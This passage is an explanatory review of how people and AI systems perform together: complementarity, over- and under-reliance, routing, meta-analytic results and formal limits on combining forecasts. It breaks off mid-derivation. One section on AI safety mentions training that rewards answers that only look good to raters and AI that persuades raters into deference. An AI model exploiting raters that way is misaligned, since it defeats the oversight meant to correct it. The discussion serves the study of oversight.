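# Human-AI teams and factored cognition: how people and AI systems perform complex tasks together

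## What is a human-AI team, and when does it do well?

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that together produce a single result, such as a diagnosis, a computer program, an illustration or a verdict on whether a statement is true. Researchers in medicine, management, human-computer interaction and AI safety study such teams, mostly with the same basic experiment, which compares how people score on a task alone, how the AI scores alone and how they score together.

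A doctor working with a diagnostic model is a convenient first example, because a diagnosis is usually right or wrong. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three. The 44 clinicians who worked without AI got 37.2% of cases right. The other 53 gave a first answer, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and could revise. Their final answers were right in 57.5% of cases. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

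The model helped the doctors considerably, but it was more accurate on these cases without them. The doctors in the AI group gained 20 points over the unaided group, or 32 points over their own first attempts, on which they scored only 25.4%, well below the unaided group. Written cases built around a single diagnosis are tidier than those on a hospital ward, and Bentegeac and colleagues decline to conclude from them that a model should replace the doctor.

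### Augmentation and complementarity

Judging a human-AI team means comparing its score with the scores of the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which some authors call synergy, is a harder test because the team must also do better than the AI alone.

Suppose a doctor alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, the model alone gets 85, and the doctor using the model gets 80. The doctor gets ten more cases right with the model, which is augmentation. There is no complementarity, because the model alone still gets five more right than the two together.

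The right standard for a hospital depends on whether it could use the model by itself. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) treat augmentation as a sensible aim where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Where full automation is an option, they argue, people who promote human-AI teams implicitly promise complementarity, since otherwise one would just use the better of the two. On average, the teams in the 106 experiments they reviewed did not achieve complementarity.

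Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the test in terms of errors. Let L_H be the error of the human alone over a set of cases, L_AI the error of the AI alone, and L_HAI the error of the team. The team achieves complementarity on those cases if

L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI).

In the example, the team's error is 0.20 and the smaller of the other two errors is 0.15, so the team does not satisfy the inequality. Ferrario and his co-authors point out that the inequality leaves a lot out. A doctor and a model who are both very inaccurate satisfy it if they are slightly more accurate together. It can hold for patients overall but fail for some group of them. It treats a gain of half a point the same as a gain of twenty, and it ignores the hour the doctor spent working with the model. Checking it also requires the true answers,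 which are only known afterwards, so it can't help a doctor decide about the patient in front of her.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

How does a doctor with an 85% model end up at 80%? It helps to split the hundred cases by who gets them right.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 25 | 5 |

The team's score depends on the 35 cases where only the doctor or only the model is right. Suppose the doctor switches to the model's answer in 16 of the 25 cases where only the model is right, and keeps her own in 4 of the 10 where only she is. The team then scores 60 + 16 + 4 = 80. The nine cases where she rejected a correct answer from the model are called under-reliance, and the six where she accepted a wrong one are called over-reliance. If she had chosen correctly in all 35 cases, the team would have scored 95.

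In the kidney trial, the problem was almost entirely under-reliance. The doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that were wrong at first and for which GPT-5's suggestion was right. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But GPT-5 was wrong on less than a quarter of the cases, so the doctors had few chances to follow it into error, and they might have fared worse with a weaker model.

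Telling the doctor to be more careful does not solve this, because if she becomes warier of the model across the board, she will accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. She needs to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and people seem to do that better when they are good at the task themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues point to an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%, so only the bird task showed complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who know birds also know when to overrule the AI, whereas people who are barely better than chance at hotel reviews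 have no basis for doing so. However, the two tasks differ in many other ways.

### Four ways to share the work

In all these examples the AI advises and the person decides, as in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 American doctors work with a customised version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some of the doctors had the model's analysis from the start. Others wrote down their own answers first and then received a synthesis of both views that pointed out the disagreements. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, against 75% for doctors with conventional reference tools. The model alone had the highest score, 90% in the paper's abstract and 87% in its results section, but that came from only 30 sampled answers and its lead over the teams was not statistically significant. The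 researchers also noticed that when the prompt already contained the doctor's answers, the model's supposedly independent analysis seemed to drift towards them, which would make it much less useful as a second opinion.

In routing, a rule rather than the doctor decides, item by item, whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call this hybridisation in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They use a simple version that accepts the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses the answer that people gave. They measured confidence by running the model up to 50 times on the same item and taking the share of runs that agreed.

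Suppose that the model has low confidence on 20 of the hundred cases described earlier. It gets 9 of those 20 right, and the doctor gets 13. On the remaining 80, the model gets 76. If the doctor takes the 20 and the model the 80, the total is 76 + 13 = 89, which beats the model's 85 and the doctor's 70. The gain comes entirely from dividing the cases, since neither the doctor nor the model has learned anything or changed the other's answers. It depends on the model's low confidence marking the cases where it is weak, and on the doctor beating the model on those cases. She can be less accurate on them than she is overall (here 65% against 70%).

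A team can also divide the task itself rather than the cases, by breaking it into subtasks and then combining the results. This is called decomposition. The model might pull the laboratory values out of a long record and list the diseases that fit them, while the doctor examines the patient and judges which treatment the patient would put up with. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that many experiments missed a chance to improve performance by having both the person and the AI make the complete decision, when the AI could have done only the parts at which it was clearly better. Their evidence for this is thin, because only three of the experiments fixed such a split in advance. The average gain over the better of the person and the AI working alone was 0.22 on a standardised scale, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true gain could easily be zero. Factored cognition, the proposal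 to solve hard problems through many small and mostly independent pieces of thinking, takes decomposition much further.

People who share a task with an AI are often called centaurs or cyborgs, depending on how they share it. A centaur, named after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse, divides the task and gives the AI distinct parts. A cyborg works with the AI at every step. For example, she might write half a paragraph, have the model finish it, cut most of what it wrote, ask it for an objection and rewrite the opening to meet that objection. In chess, "centaur" is used more loosely for any team of a human and a chess engine. Garry Kasparov played in the first match between computer-assisted grandmasters in 1998.

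Agents change the person's job again. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps with little or no human input between them, so the person directs the work at the start and reviews the results at the end. A doctor might ask an agent to search a year of hospital records for patients with undiagnosed kidney disease and draft a letter to each. She sees the letters but not the several thousand small choices behind them, whereas a doctor weighing a single suggestion can see all of it. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, a theoretical commentary, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that people working with agents cannot assume they know which steps the agent will take, whether its fluent output is based on anything, or whether it will behave the same way next month, since developers update models and users' stored preferences accumulate.

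Engineers met a version of this problem long before language models. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review from the US National Academies, reports that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to know what is going on and to be able to take over when it fails. People who only monitor lose track and turn to other tasks, and freeing them for those tasks is often the reason for installing the automation. Studies have generally favoured letting the operator, rather than the system, decide how much to automate, since the operator can then prepare for the change. However, the review notes that this research is limited and that a busy operator may have no time to make the switch.

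Real teams mix these arrangements. A hospital could have a model read the easy scans alone and advise the radiologist on the hard ones.

### Licklider and Engelbart

People hoped that they and computers would think better together before any computer was capable of it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) borrowed the biological term for a close union of two dissimilar organisms, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot do without each other. He had recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: looking things up, converting other people's data, and plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once plotted. He was the only subject, and admitted that the sample was inadequate. From this record he drew a division of labour that is still recognisable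 today, in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems whose designers had aimed for full automation but fallen short, leaving people to do the rest. In those systems, he wrote, the people are there "more to help than to be helped". He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would work together. An Air Force study group's estimate implied that this interim would last about 15 years, though Licklider allowed that it might last 10 or 500.

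Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, the engineer Douglas Engelbart described an architect working at a three-foot screen. The architect sketches a building on a hillside while a computer "clerk" redraws the excavation, looks up catalogue data and calculates that one window will dazzle drivers on the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart argued that the computer is one part of a larger system. He listed four means by which people extend their abilities: artifacts, language, methods and training. A new machine would lose most of its potential value without new methods and trained users. He also held that people solve large problems only by breaking them into steps small enough for a human mind, and that they use these four means to do so.

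Engelbart compared a person with good tools to the same person without them, so in present terms he was aiming for augmentation. Complementarity becomes a separate question only when the machine can do the whole job alone, and the computer he called a clerk could not.

### Why AI safety researchers care

The end of Licklider's interim is a practical problem for AI safety, because developers rely on human judgement to train and check their systems. Raters, the people or models that judge whether an output is correct or acceptable, score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. This is part of oversight, which means judging what an AI produces or does in order to train, evaluate or correct it. Once the tasks become too hard for the raters, they start approving answers that merely look good, and training rewards those answers. Another AI could do the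 judging, but its judgements would need checking too. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore want teams of people and AI that judge better than either could alone, even where the AI under review surpasses human experts. They call this aim amplified oversight. Augmentation is not enough to achieve it, because a rater who gets better only by copying an AI assistant adds no check on the assistant. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which would leave little point in having a human there.

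## Do human-AI teams beat their better member?

On average, they do not. The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, the teams did better than the people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The results varied very widely, however, and depended a lot on whether the person or the AI was stronger to begin with.

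### The 106 experiments

In July 2023 Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to describe an original experiment, be written in English, and report how people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, with enough statistical detail to calculate the size of the differences. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and yielded 370 comparisons, because many of the papers tested several conditions or scored the same task in several ways.

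Requiring all three scores excludes the many experiments that compare people with and without AI but never test the AI by itself, as well as any task that neither people nor AI could do alone.

The experiments measured accuracy, error, quality and time, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g. Leaving aside a small correction for small samples, it is

g = (team's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

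The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. If it is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the team is 5 points ahead. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For measures such as time, where less is better, the researchers flipped the sign, so a positive g always means the team did better.

On average, teams performed worse than their better member, with an effect of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They performed better than people alone (+0.64, 0.53 to 0.74) and better than their weaker member, whether that was the person or the AI (+1.14). The average team therefore performed between its two members, closer to the better one.

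The loss is fairly robust, staying between −0.19 and −0.28 when any single experiment or paper is left out. If journals favored success stories, the loss would look smaller than it is, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of such a bias in this comparison. They did find signs of it in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high.

Results vary too widely for the average effect of −0.23 to predict how a particular team, such as a hospital's doctors working with an AI system, will fare. The team outperformed both members in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons on decision tasks scored by accuracy, although some of those leads were small enough to be luck. The true effects have an estimated variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is nearly five times the average loss.

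### Who is stronger, and at what

Vaccaro and colleagues tested about a dozen features of the experiments to see which went with better or worse teams. Two stood out.

| | Comparisons | Team against its better member (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
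| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

The relative strength of the person and the AI made the bigger difference. Teams outperformed both members when the person was better alone, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, even though people gained more from the AI's help in those experiments than in the others.

The fake hotel reviews from Cabrera and colleagues' experiment (55% for people, 73% for the AI, 69% together) show how a person can make a team less accurate than its AI. Take 100 reviews and suppose that the person and the AI make mistakes independently. Both are then right on about 40 reviews, only the AI on 33, only the person on 15, and neither on 12. A review is either fake or genuine, so they disagree on the 48 reviews that only one of them gets right, and the person has to decide whose answer to use. Always siding with the AI would get 33 of these right,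 for a total of 73. To score 69, people would have had to choose correctly on 29 of them, which is more than the 24 expected from tossing a coin but fewer than the 33 from always siding with the AI.

The same calculation for the bird pictures (81 for people, 73 for the AI, 90 together) leaves 36 pictures that only one of them gets right. People who ignored the AI would get 22 of those, and the team must have got about 31. These numbers are only illustrative because they assume that people and the AI make mistakes independently, when in fact a blurred picture is hard for both. But in general, a team that chooses between two answers beats its better member only if it chooses correctly more often than that member does in cases where exactly one answer is right.

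Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that skilled people may know better when to overrule the AI, but part of the result probably comes from how the experiments were set up. In nearly all of them the person made the final decision, so any useful advice lifted the team above the person alone. That was enough for the team to beat its better member when the person was stronger, but when the AI was stronger, the advice first had to close the gap between the person and the AI.

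The other feature was the type of task. In a decision task, participants choose from a set of options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation suits teams because it combines parts that need insight with a lot of routine work, which an AI can do as well as a person or better. For example, an illustrator may come up with the idea for an image and have the model fill in details such as foliage.

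Neither having the AI explain its answer nor having it show how confident it was made a significant difference, though researchers had studied both features heavily.

### How far the result reaches

People often overstate the finding about creation tasks. It rests on 34 comparisons, and the confidence interval around the gain includes zero, so it does not establish that teams beat their better member at these tasks. The data do support a difference between the two kinds of task (p = 0.006).

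Almost everything in the sample also predates the wide use of large language models, and some experiments used no real AI, only output that the researchers had made up to look like an AI's. The results do improve over time. Experiments from 2020 show an average loss of 0.56 and those from 2021 a loss of 0.47, while the averages for 2022 and the first half of 2023 are +0.01 and +0.11, neither distinguishable from zero. Researchers may have been learning to build better teams, a possibility Vaccaro and colleagues allow for, though they note that such progress would be slow next to that of AI itself. But the later experiments may simply have used AIs that were weaker relative to their participants. That could explain why, from 2020 to 2022, the teams' lead over people alone hardly changed while their result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to +0.82.

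In the meta-analysis, the person nearly always made the final decision, so the results mostly show how well people use AI advice. Three experiments instead fixed a division of labour in advance, and two of them found complementarity. In one, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and corrected the features that the AI relied on, after which the AI made the assessment. This reached 93% accuracy, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI. The other used a form of routing, in which a model learned to predict how well people would classify each image and passed on those they were likely to classify better than it would. This reached 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI. In the third experiment, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves. Three experiments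 are too few to support a conclusion, but they show how much is left untested when experiments only study advice.

One referee raised a more basic objection in the *Peer Review Information* that Nature Human Behaviour published with the paper. The referee pointed out that algorithms already beat people on average at reading scans or predicting who will break bail. Hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare but very serious mistakes, which a comparison of average scores cannot show. The referee added that an error rate of 1%, or even 0.1%, can cripple a software system.

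A team can be less accurate than its AI and still do less harm. In a made-up example, an AI reading 1,000 scans makes 50 errors, five of them severe, and each severe error does as much harm as 100 ordinary ones. A radiologist working with the AI makes 60 errors on the same scans, one of them severe. The team's accuracy is 94%, against 95% for the AI alone, but its errors do 59 + 100 = 159 units of harm, against 45 + 500 = 545 for the AI alone.

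The referee read an early draft that covered only 25 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by recommending measures that weight errors by how much harm they do, and said that comparing teams with people alone is also appropriate for high-stakes work. They accepted the objection but didn't resolve it, because the 370 comparisons still measure ordinary performance. The referee, however, offered no evidence that people do catch rare disasters, and it would be unwise to assume so, because people who supervise reliable automation tend to stop paying attention.

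### Is complementarity the right test?

Ferrario and colleagues go further, arguing that the gaps they find in the measure mean complementarity should not be the gold standard for human-AI teams. They propose treating it instead as evidence about whether a way of working is reliable.

Their argument borrows from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor and a model cannot check it, but she can reasonably ask whether this doctor, using this model in this way, usually reaches sound diagnoses. A record of complementarity helps answer that, since it indicates that the doctor and model together are more reliable than either alone. But she also needs to know whether someone validated the process on patients like her, whether the doctor was trained in how the model fails, and whether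 anyone rechecks the results when the developer updates the model.

On this account, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable team. No team could beat an AI that never made a mistake, but a doctor who simply passed on its answers would be perfectly reliable. A team can also outscore both its members when the person is an untrained user whose success will not last.

The criticism is right about what the patient should want to know, but complementarity is about a different question. A hospital that pays a doctor to check a model's output needs to know whether the checking makes the output more accurate. If the AI were flawless, a test for complementarity would show that checking doesn't help, which is correct and useful. The hospital may still want the doctor there for legal reasons or to talk to the patient, but then it should give those reasons instead of claiming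 that the doctor improves accuracy.

Beating the unaided person is a much easier test for the team to pass. Another of the journal's referees remarked that it is hardly synergy when a stronger AI improves a weaker person's performance, since people also do better with Google, Word or Photoshop. Vaccaro and colleagues had called this "weak synergy" and renamed it augmentation. It is therefore sensible to keep complementarity as the test of whether both members contribute, and to report also how large the gain was, how much time it took and which errors remained.

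### Results with language models

Better AI has not reversed the result so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and lost to their better member by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The loss is larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap too much to conclude that teams are getting worse.

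The newer meta-analysis did not require studies to measure the AI alone, and only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons did. It is therefore much better evidence for augmentation than for or against complementarity. AI agents also searched for the studies, screened them and extracted the figures. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent built on a different family of models check more, but they call their audit a sanity check and accept that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics.

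With more data, dividing the labour is now associated with better results on both measures (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better member), consistent with the tentative evidence from the three earlier experiments. Explanations, which had seemed to make no difference, are now associated with larger gains over people alone. Both findings are exploratory, and experiments that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways that improve results.

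In both Bentegeac and colleagues' kidney trial and Everett and colleagues' trial with GPT-4, doctors with the model outperformed doctors without it but did not outperform the model alone.

A clear exception comes from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which 69 people in a classroom played a game about managing the stock of a single product, using real sales data from the clothing chain H&M. In each period, the player decides how many units to order. Sales earn money, leftover stock costs money, and sales are lost when the product is out of stock. Deliveries can arrive late or not at all.

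Two kinds of software could help. A standard formula estimates demand from past sales, sets a target stock level and orders enough to reach it. A language model receives the formula's suggestion, the product description and the date, and can depart from the suggestion. Each participant was assigned three products to play, each under a different arrangement, and Baek and colleagues also ran the software without participants. The score is profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over.

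| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, shown the formula's order | 0.482 |
| Person, shown the formula's order | 0.466 |
| Person, shown the formula's order and the model's order with its reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model, with advice from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who saw the model's order and made the final decision scored about 10% above the better of the person alone and the model alone (p = 0.0001). The person alone already had the formula, but this doesn't undermine the result, because the model had it too. The experiment shows what people and language models add to each other on top of a good formula, but not how people with no help would perform.

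An average like this can mislead, as Baek and colleagues recognise. Suppose the AI scores 50 and, working alone, half the people score 40 and half score 60. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the teams average 55, which beats both the AI's 50 and the people's average of 50. Yet no team scores higher than its better member would alone.

To rule this out, one would want to see the same person play the same product with and without the model, which is impossible once they have seen the demand. Baek and colleagues instead prove a lower bound. Let F_a(t) be the share of people whose better option, playing alone or copying the AI, would score at most t, and let F_b(t) be the share who score at most t when working with the AI. Then the share of people who truly gain is at least the largest value, over all t, of

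F_a(t) − F_b(t).

If 70% of people would score at most 0.5 with their better option, but only 30% score that low with the AI, then at least 40% must have gained. For the three products, the estimated minimum shares of people who gained were 60%, 30% and 36%. The first estimate is persuasive, but the other two are less so because there were only about 20 people per product and arrangement, and a sizeable gap can appear by chance in samples that small. The average gain per person was also clearly positive only for the first product.

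This team succeeded where most do not partly because its members were close in strength, at 0.466 and 0.482, whereas in the hotel reviews the AI was 18 points ahead. The players could also see what the model had missed. When orders vanished in transit, the formula kept counting them as incoming stock and the model did not always detect the loss, but people ordered more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand, and ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. They saw the actual demand after every order, so they could learn when the model was wrong. Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis lacked such feedback, according to the reanalysis *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025).

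When the model placed the orders and people only gave advice every four periods, they scored no better together than the model did alone. Baek and colleagues caution that stronger models or better ways of passing on advice could narrow or reverse the gap between having people advise and having them decide. A stronger model might also leave players with fewer mistakes to catch, and the results come from only three products.

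## Why do most combinations fall short of what is possible?

The average human-AI team scores below its better member for two main reasons. Often the person and the AI get the same items wrong, so combining their answers gains little. When they get different items wrong, the team could do better, but someone has to work out which of two conflicting answers is right, usually without the information needed to tell.

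### Error overlap

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 questions.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

The person scores 70 and the AI 80. An oracle, an imaginary router that picks a correct answer whenever the person or the AI has one, would score 90. It would miss the other ten questions because both the person and the AI get them wrong.

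A real router also makes mistakes. Suppose it starts from the AI's answers and switches to the person's on 11 of the 30 questions that only one of them gets right. The person was right on six of those and the AI on five. The team then scores 80 + 6 − 5 = 81, gaining one of the ten available points. To gain anything, the router must be right in more than half of its switches.

The most that a team can gain this way follows from the table. Let B be the share of items both get right, H the share only the person gets right, and A the share only the AI gets right. The oracle scores B + H + A and the better source scores B + max(H, A). The difference is

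min(H, A),

the smaller of the two "only one is right" shares. Here it is 10.

That share depends on error overlap, which is how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same items. In the next table, their scores stay at 70 and 80 and only the overlap changes.

| Both wrong | Only person right | Only AI right | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| 6 | 14 | 24 | 94 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
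| 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 |

If the two made mistakes independently, they would both be wrong on about 6 questions, as in the second row. In the last row, the person knows nothing that the AI doesn't, so the best policy is to use the AI's answer every time. The possible gain from adding a person also shrinks as the AI improves, because an AI that scores 95 leaves at most 5 errors to catch.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a team that always adopts one of its members' answers cannot beat the oracle, which picks the best of those answers in each case. This holds for any task and any way of scoring errors. Ferrario defines complementarity as beating the oracle, a much stricter test than beating the better member overall. His finding that complementarity is often impossible therefore does not mean that teams can't beat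 their better member.

A team can beat the oracle if it produces an answer that neither member gave. If a person values a house at £280,000, an AI values it at £340,000 and it sells for £310,000, the average of the two valuations is right. Something similar can happen with diagnoses. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from one of them means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. Two flags mean an 83% chance, assuming the doctor and the AI raise false alarms independently. If they wrongly flag the same patients, the second flag adds much less.

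### What a good combination requires

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much the mistakes people make differ from those machines make. They distorted 1,200 photographs of things like chairs, bears and bicycles, each to four degrees, and collected nearly 29,000 classifications from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same images. An algorithm combined the answers in pairs, after learning from images with known labels how accurate each source was and how strongly the two sources' judgements were correlated.

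The correlation was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, and only about 0.4 between a person and a network. A mixed pair could therefore beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is what Steyvers and colleagues mean by complementarity. This is a harder test than beating each member alone, because adding a second person or network also helps. In some cases, a network less accurate than people improved a person's answers more than another person would have.

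This only works if the two are fairly close in ability. Let s_H and s_M stand for how clearly the person and the machine separate the right label from the wrong ones, relative to the noise in their judgements, and let ρ be the correlation between them. In a slightly rewritten form of Steyvers and colleagues' result, the accuracy of a pair rises with

(s_H² + s_M² − 2ρ·s_H·s_M) / (1 − ρ²).

The correlation between members' judgements was 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks. At those values, a mixed pair is predicted to outperform both other kinds of pair if the network is at least 79% as strong as the person and the person is at least 72% as strong as the network. If the person's and the network's judgements were uncorrelated, 48% and 41% would be enough. Less correlation therefore allows a bigger gap in ability, but even with no correlation, a very weak member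 isn't worth including.

Under the formula, a higher correlation can even help when one member is much weaker than the other, because the algorithm can use the weaker source to estimate the noise they share and subtract it from the stronger one. A doctor probably couldn't do this in her head.

Confidence ratings made the algorithm much more accurate. On the most distorted images, it was right 63.6% of the time with the answers alone, 70.7% when it also had the networks' confidence scores, and 72.2% when it had people's ratings as well. Accounting for which labels each source tended to confuse raised this to 74.8%. But the algorithm had plenty of labelled examples, and nobody had to decide whether to believe a network. The results show what a good method of combining answers can achieve, which may be much more than people achieve in practice.

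### Why confidence is not enough

Without the labelled examples, it is not necessarily safe for a team to follow whichever member is more confident, even if both are calibrated. Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases to which they give a 70% chance turn out positive.

Here is an invented example of how that goes wrong. A doctor and a model each estimate the chance that a patient is ill, and each diagnoses the illness if the estimate is above 50%. Two clinics have 100 patients each. When the two estimates differ, the doctor's is higher half the time.

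| The two estimates | Patients | Ill in clinic A | Ill in clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 70% | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| One 70%, the other 40% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Both 40% | 35 | 20 | 5 |

In both clinics, the doctor and the model are perfectly calibrated, and each diagnoses 65 patients correctly. An estimate of 70% is more confident than one of 40% because it is further from 50%. Following the more confident estimate gives the correct diagnosis for 80 patients in clinic B but only 50 in clinic A, which is worse than either the doctor or the model alone. Averaging the two estimates gives the same results. A stricter rule, under which the diagnosis is made only if both estimates are 70%, is right for 80 patients in clinic A and 50 in clinic B. The estimates don't show which clinic one is in, so someone has to find out what happened to the patients on whom the doctor and the model disagreed.

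Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning the calibrated probabilities of two or more team members into a yes or a no will, in some setting, do worse than the least accurate member. The only exceptions are rules that essentially always follow the same member.

Peng and colleagues found one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated forecaster who is completely certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, since a 95% estimate is right 95% of the time over all cases but may be right far less often in the cases where the other forecaster disagrees. Based on this, they suggest a modest form of teamwork in which one member decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

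The theorem does not apply if the members' errors are independent, or if there is data on how their answers jointly relate to the true outcomes. A hospital can't make its doctors' errors independent of its model's, because both have learned from much of the same medicine. But it can collect the data by recording the doctor's and the model's answers before either influences the other, along with the true outcome.

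The theorem is about guarantees, so it does not show that bad settings like clinic A are common. It also covers only rules whose inputs are two numbers, whereas a doctor who disagrees with a model can go back to the patient or read the model's reasons.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask whether a cautious person can use an AI's forecasts in a way that can't leave them worse off, even when outcomes are expensive to observe. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to forecast a hundred experiments and compare the forecasts with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out how good the model is.

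There is if the model tends to guess too high when she guesses too low, provided its forecasts are at least somewhat related to the truth. She can then move her forecast a little in the direction in which the model differs from what her own forecast would lead her to expect. If their errors tend to go the same way, she needs

γ < δ·v.

Here γ is the largest covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the model's, δ is the smallest she thinks possible between the model's forecasts and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. If a fifth of that variation is noise, δ must be more than five times γ. The better she is at forecasting, the smaller v is and the harder the condition is to meet. So when errors are shared, the people who can safely use the model are mostly those who forecast badly without it.

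Byun and Wilder compared the errors of people and of OpenAI's GPT-5 models on two sets of forecasts. Their errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Prompts that asked the model to think differently from people made the correlation negative in only one case, when asking for contrarian reasoning about the experiments lowered it to −0.338. Even then, combining the human and model forecasts lowered the mean squared error by only about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

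The correlation of 0.963 may exaggerate the problem. The human forecasts on ForecastBench had a mean squared error of 0.514, whereas always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scored as 0 or 1 would give 0.25. With forecasts that far off, much of the correlation could come from one large error that affects the whole set. A simple recalibration of the human forecasts reduced their error to 0.154, and the model then added almost nothing.

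### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a person who knows exactly how accurate an AI is can go wrong by treating its advice as independent of what she already knows, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. If a radiologist and an AI both notice the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence for her than a second opinion based on a blood test would be. If she gives the two equal weight, she counts the shadow twice.

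Amin and colleagues built a model of this mistake. It applies, for example, to an estate agent estimating what a house will sell for. She knows what houses in the area usually sell for, has inspected this one, and has an estimate from an AI. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a precise source has small errors. Her general knowledge has precision p, her inspection h, and the AI's estimate a. Without the AI, her expected squared error is 1/(p + h). If the AI works alone with the same general knowledge, its expected squared error is 1/(p + a).

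The model treats information as a large pool of small clues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the agent already has. Shared clues are part of her own information, so λa can't be larger than h.

She weights each source by its precision and divides by the total, T = p + h + a. This would be exactly right if the errors were unrelated, and her expected squared error would be (p + h + a)/T², which is 1/T. But the shared clues make her error and the AI's move together. Their covariance is λ/h, and since she gives the two sources weights of h/T and a/T, this adds 2·h·a·(λ/h)/T², or 2λa/T². Her loss with the AI's help is therefore

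1/T + 2λa/T².

The table shows three cases with p = 1 and h = 4. The last column gives the loss for someone who sees the same two estimates but correctly accounts for the overlap.

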